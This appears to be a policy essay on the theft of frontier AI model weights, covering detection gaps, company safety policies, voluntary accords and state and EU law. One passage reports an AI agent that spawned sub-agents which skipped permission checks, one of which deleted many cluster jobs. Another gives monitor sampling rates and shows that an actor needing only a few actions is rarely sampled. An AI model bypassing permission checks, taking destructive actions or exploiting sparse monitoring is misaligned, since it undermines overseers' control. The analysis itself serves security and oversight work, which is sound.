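| What escaped | How people found out |
|---|---|
| LLaMA's weights, 2023 | Someone posted them publicly |
| A Mistral model's weights, 2024 | Someone posted them publicly |
| OpenAI employees' discussions, 2023 | The company told its staff; a newspaper told the public more than a year later |
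| Google's files on AI chips, from 2022 | Google noticed a later upload and then searched for earlier ones |
| Use of Mythos Preview, 2026 | An outsider tipped off Anthropic |

A state that stole a model would want none of these things to happen. It would not post the weights, because doing so would end its advantage and alert the developer. It could run the copy on an isolated network for its own researchers or hackers. The original file would still be in place and work as before, so no one at the company would have a reason to look for a thief. If the thief took the weights slowly or used an employee's login, the traces might be a few entries in logs that held millions.

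An incident in Anthropic's August report shows how much detection can depend on visible damage. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which outdated instructions allowed to skip the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs on the cluster. Neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents' work was monitored. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared, a sign that copying a file would not have left. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

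Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping those checks, but its automated monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. It also often checks only a sample of the activity it does cover. According to rud.is, one monitor checks 25 percent of the potentially harmful actions that agents take through common coding tools, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools.

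If the monitor picked 0.2 percent of individual requests at random, the chance that it would read at least one of *n* suspicious requests would be 1 − 0.998ⁿ, or 18 percent for 100 requests and 86 percent for 1,000. At a 25 percent sampling rate, ten requests would already give a 94 percent chance. The monitor must also recognize the request as suspicious, and staff review only about 50 cases a week by hand. These monitors are meant to detect misbehaving models, and the company has other controls for human spies. But with both kinds of detection, an attacker who needs only a few actions is much less likely to appear in a sample.

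A control can also fail without anyone noticing. For the eleven months when 50,000 contractors were giving feedback, Anthropic's filters against requests for help with biological weapons were off for that traffic. The setting that turned them off also stopped the company from recording what they would have flagged. Because Anthropic had kept transcripts, it could later search the conversations, about 133 million exchanges, and it found no evidence of worrying misuse. A company that discovered an old gap in its protection of weights would need equally complete records of who had copied what, but many organizations delete such logs after some months.

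### What silence is worth

Even a developer that discovers a theft may not announce it. Breach-reporting laws often concern personal data, not model weights. An announcement could frighten customers and investors. It would also alert the thief that the company knew, so investigators might ask for silence. OpenAI kept quiet about the 2023 intrusion for over a year, with no sign that it was required to disclose it.

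The absence of a confirmed theft is more reassuring the more likely it is that a theft would have become public. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a spy has already stolen a closed frontier model. If nine in ten such thefts would be public knowledge by now, the absence of a confirmed theft should lower that estimate to about 2 percent. If only one in four would be, the estimate should fall only to about 16 percent. For any initial estimate *p* and chance *q* that a theft would have become known, the revised estimate is *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

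*q* is probably high for an ordinary criminal who wants to sell a model or show it off, so the lack of confirmed cases is decent evidence that criminals have not yet stolen a leading closed model. It is probably low for an intelligence service, as RAND's national security experts found for state operations in general. A government that detects another's theft may also keep quiet about it to protect its own sources.

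The silence therefore fits the December ratings without confirming them. It is weak evidence about whether any state has exploited the gaps they describe.

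## Who should require and pay for protection

Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend less on security than society would want. The first is that much of the harm from a breach could fall on other people. If a state copied a developer's best model, the developer could go on selling it, but someone could use the stolen copy to attack a hospital and harm its patients. Nevo's example is a foreign state that plants a back door in an American AI system for use in a future war. The company's profits stay the same until the war starts. The second reason is that a company that invests heavily in security while its rivals don't puts itself at a competitive disadvantage.

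A calculation with invented figures illustrates the gap. Suppose a security program costs a company $300 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 10 to 4 percent. If a theft would cost the company $3 billion in lost business, the program saves it an expected $180 million a year, so a company that considers only its own interests won't buy it. If the theft would also do $7 billion of harm to others, the program prevents expected total losses of $600 million a year, twice its cost.

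Nobody has a good estimate of how much a theft would harm people outside the company, and the harm depends on what the thief takes. Stealing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could cause harm greater than the value of any company. Stealing a method that makes training cheaper could cause little harm, and someone who thinks such methods should spread would count some of that harm as a benefit. The case for outside pressure is therefore stronger for the weights of dangerous models than for most know-how.

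Making companies pay damages after a theft would solve only part of the problem. Victims would have to show that a stolen model was involved, and damages for the worst harms could exceed the company's assets. The remaining options are voluntary commitments by companies, legal requirements and government support.

### Anthropic's promises from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, which matched a model's dangerous abilities with the safeguards it needed, including protection of its weights. GovAI notes that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The third level, ASL-3, called for security that would probably stop attackers not backed by a state and would make theft very expensive for states. Anthropic left the higher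 levels largely undefined.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on May 22, 2025. Eight days earlier, it had made the standard easier to meet by excluding "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.2 of its policy defined these as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request more access. They include many of the people who could most easily steal a model. Anthropic may have been right that it couldn't yet stop them, and an honest, narrower promise is better than a false one. But a promise doesn't constrain a company much if the company can rewrite it the week before it takes effect.

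Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which explains the company's February rewrite of the policy, reports that earlier versions pushed the company to develop stronger safeguards and that ASL-3 proved feasible at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't confidently claim that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies ended after more powerful models had come out. Governments acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Anthropic concluded that one company might be unable to reach the higher levels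 alone, and gave RAND's judgment of SL5 as an example.

The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table lists the parts of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, that are most relevant to theft.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
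|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
| Automate AI research, or greatly speed it up | Complete "moonshot" research projects on security; log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats | Security roughly in line with SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

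For the two more dangerous abilities, Anthropic recommends stronger protection than it promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the reference to SL4 but objected to this gap. Anthropic presents its recommendations as what is needed to keep the risk low, so by its own account anything less is insufficient. Mowshowitz would expect the company to try hard to meet them itself, but doubts that the policy will make it do so.

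Anthropic's main answer is that the risk depends on what every developer does, but it accepts a stricter duty if it is clearly ahead. If it has built or will soon build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to do the same, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The condition is sensible because a leader has the most room to slow down, but Anthropic decides whether the condition is met.

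The company also publishes goals and reports on whether it has met them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company had chosen two "moonshot" projects and begun work on them by April 2026, which met its goal of launching such projects. Meeting that goal doesn't show that the weights are safer. Anthropic's risk reports, due every three to six months, contain more information about its defenses. The policy guarantees an outside review of a report in only two cases. One is when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version. The other is when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

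### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the White House accord

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies also tie safeguards to a model's abilities. Nevo criticized the early 2025 versions. DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He wrote that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

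DeepMind's current framework has since added "Security Level 2+", which extends to insiders. Outsiders can compare DeepMind's plans with RAND's scale fairly easily, while Anthropic is clearer about which attackers it doesn't expect to stop. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires security controls for models with "High" capability but doesn't tie them to a RAND level, and it gives outsiders the least to check of the three.

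All these policies are voluntary, as is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could examine how a company guards its weights, but the accord is legally unenforceable, so a company that left weights out of the audit would face no legal penalty.

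### Legal duties in California, New York and the European Union

Laws can make such promises harder to break. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act places a general cybersecurity duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a way to show that they comply.

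| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect weights | Publish and follow a framework that covers how the developer secures unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders | Much the same | Provide "adequate" cybersecurity; signatories of the code also state which attackers they aim to stop and adopt suitable measures |
| Who checks | The attorney general enforces the law; the emergency services office receives incident reports | The attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
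| Time to report | 15 days for a critical safety incident | 72 hours for a critical safety incident | 5 days for a serious security breach |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California sets no minimum level of protection. A developer that described SL2 measures in its framework and carried them out would meet its duty, even if its model needed SL4. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework or makes materially misleading statements about complying with it. But a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

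The European code sets more of a minimum. Signatories must aim to stop at least insiders and outsiders not backed by a state, which is close to the range SL3 covers. The code's measures include a register of every place where the weights are stored, encryption, background checks and independent security reviews, though signatories may use alternatives that achieve the same aims. The code exempts models less capable than one anyone can already download, because stealing them would give a thief little.

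Under California's definition, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A developer that discovered a foreign service had copied its model and was quietly using it for research would not have to report the theft. The European code and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for American legislation, both treat the exfiltration of weights as a reportable breach in itself. Removing California's condition about deaths and injuries would burden developers very little and would let governments learn of thefts that companies might otherwise keep quiet, though not of thefts the companies had missed.

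The penalties also differ greatly. In the invented example, the security program costs the company $120 million a year more than it saves, and a $1 million fine would barely change that. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the European maximum is $600 million, so a 20 percent chance of the full fine would offset the $120 million. The European fine is therefore large enough to affect the company's decision, provided the AI Office can discover poor security before a theft exposes it.

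*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organization, defends California's approach. The law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and publish evidence, because they have much of the technical expertise, while the state checks their claims. The report argues that rules written too early can entrench ineffective practices, that waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm, and that disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for better rules later.

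Checks on how well companies protect weights are still weak. California doesn't require independent testing of the defenses that a company describes in its framework, and a published framework can't reveal much detail without helping attackers. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate companies and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. State laws also face opposition from the White House, which issued an executive order in December 2025 to combat state regulation of AI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

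### Whether the law should demand more

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, said AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Mehta's account of the Financial Times report on their security. The incentive problem is one reason to agree with her. Another is Anthropic's policy, which promises less than it recommends because competitors might not follow. A common requirement would remove much of that excuse, at least among companies under the same law.

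The main objection is that a detailed rule can soon become outdated. A law that had copied RAND's list, for example, would have let companies below ISL4 delay adopting post-quantum encryption, even after the December warning. Lawmakers could avoid this by naming the attackers a developer must withstand and letting it choose its defenses, as the European code largely does.

Someone would then have to judge whether the defenses were good enough. A law could prevent disputes like the one over Anthropic's December rating by giving independent assessors access to internal systems and letting them report privately to a regulator. Independent assessment would be more useful than a longer list of measures, because a company can adopt every measure and still leave an old copy of the weights on a test server.

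Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) would bear the cost of new rules. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Meserole (2026) argues that new AI capabilities don't call for novel security practices, and that strengthening existing channels between companies and government would be faster than creating new institutions. He declined to argue for or against particular policies. His argument holds well up to about SL3, where most measures come from ordinary good practice. It is weaker at SL5, where Thiergart and colleagues say some requirements depart significantly from current practice.

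In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published Nevo's essay, suggest three tests for any new policy on automated AI research. It should cost little if the feared risks don't appear, it shouldn't put cautious developers at a disadvantage, and it shouldn't create a regulator that others could easily misuse. A duty to report stolen weights passes all three. A legal minimum of SL3 probably passes too, since the companies that had done least on security would pay the most. A legal duty to reach SL5 would fail the cost test today, because nobody has yet shown that a company can meet that standard.

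### What only a government can supply

Even a company that wanted to reach SL5 would lack some of what it needs. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited", and a company's information about threats is limited too. A developer can see attempts to break into its own network, but it can't see that a foreign service has begun recruiting people in its city or has found a flaw in a product it uses. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen wants AI companies to receive classified threat assessments.

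The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, making it one of the few measures that scored well on both. Some of the obstacles are legal, and Meserole asks for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, and on whether the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give to agencies. His organization's members already share threat information under a voluntary agreement.

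Governments can also test security with their own attackers. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA try to break into the most important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws, physical intrusion and employees' logins. Commercial testers can't legally or practically fully imitate a leading intelligence service. The government tests would give the best evidence yet of whether an SL4 or SL5 system works as intended, which RAND's expert panels could only estimate.

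Governments could also contribute technology. Nevo wants American agencies to license or release more of their methods for resisting tampering and suppressing stray signals, so that chipmakers can build them into ordinary products. This could teach rivals how American equipment protects its secrets, so agencies would need to choose which methods to release.

### A national sprint toward SL5

Nevo proposes combining these forms of help in a program lasting two to three years. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the defense, energy and commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and others. The program would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and supporting services such as the quarterly attacks.

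The NSA and its partners would give software developers better tools for finding weaknesses in the code they depend on. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to replace insecure components and to prove mathematically that software behaves as intended. Officials would first study whether existing sites could be adapted, then fund Nevo's small pilot sites. These could also house a model securely in an emergency if its importance became clear only after training.

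If the pilots succeeded, the government and companies would build full-scale SL5 data centers. Nevo expects these to cost tens of billions of dollars but doesn't break the figure down. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

The program wouldn't require anyone to use SL5 immediately. Like the SL5 Task Force, Nevo wants SL5 to be available before it is needed, and he leaves open whether the government would later require it, encourage it or rely on companies to adopt it. He argues that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow AI research. This answers much of the objection about lost productivity for now, but companies that face the same competition later may be just as reluctant to switch the protections on.

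His case for building large data centers with public money is weaker than his case for vetting, threat information and pilots. His essay doesn't take into account RAND's August 2026 design, which companies might be able to build themselves. Some developers could also pay for a good deal of protection on their own. Anthropic, for example, announced in 2026 that it had raised $65 billion in one funding round.

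### Dividing the bill

A company that can afford security may still have no reason to pay for other people's safety. In the invented example, a public subsidy of $120 million a year would be just enough to make the security program worth buying for the company, and the program would spare people outside the company an expected $420 million of harm a year. A legal requirement would provide the same protection, but the company, and eventually its customers and investors, would pay for it.

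Requiring companies to pay for their own protection costs taxpayers less than a subsidy and seems fairer, because the companies profit from the models that create the risk. It could also push out smaller developers, since much of the cost of a guarded building or a vetting department is the same whatever the company's size. A subsidy avoids some of this problem, but the government has to know how much extra money a company needs, and the company has a reason to exaggerate. The government could avoid much of this difficulty by paying for one set of threat reports, hardware tests or vetting procedures that every developer could use without revealing its costs.

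### When help becomes control

Government help can turn into government control. This has already happened in the United States, though with testing models before release, not protecting weights. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues that a testing program the administration called voluntary became a licensing system. Officials forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Ball's main complaint is that nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

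The administration later talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for judging models' cyber risks but didn't plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The article sees some value in privacy, because such tests can reveal useful methods of attack and defense. Some privacy is useful for security standards too. A regulator shouldn't publish the weak points of a company's data center, but it can publish which attackers the company has to withstand, who will assess the company and how it can appeal.

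Those who review a company's security may also lack independence. Hatheway argues that a review run by intelligence agencies and shaped by the industry would be no better than relying on the judgment of a few chief executives. Intelligence agencies know most about how states steal secrets, but they may want to use the models they help protect. They would be well suited to testing a company's defenses with simulated attacks and briefing its staff, while a civilian regulator, which has less interest in using the models, could decide whether the company had met its duties.

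How much control a developer gives up depends on the kind of government help it accepts. Classified briefings and test attacks leave the company in control of its buildings and weights, while a government-owned data center would give the state control of the facility where the model runs. Government vetting of staff falls between these, because an agency that can refuse or withdraw clearances can influence who works on the most capable models. To keep officials from using clearances to punish researchers who criticize them, the law could limit the grounds for refusal to specific security risks, and employees could have a right to appeal to someone outside the agency.
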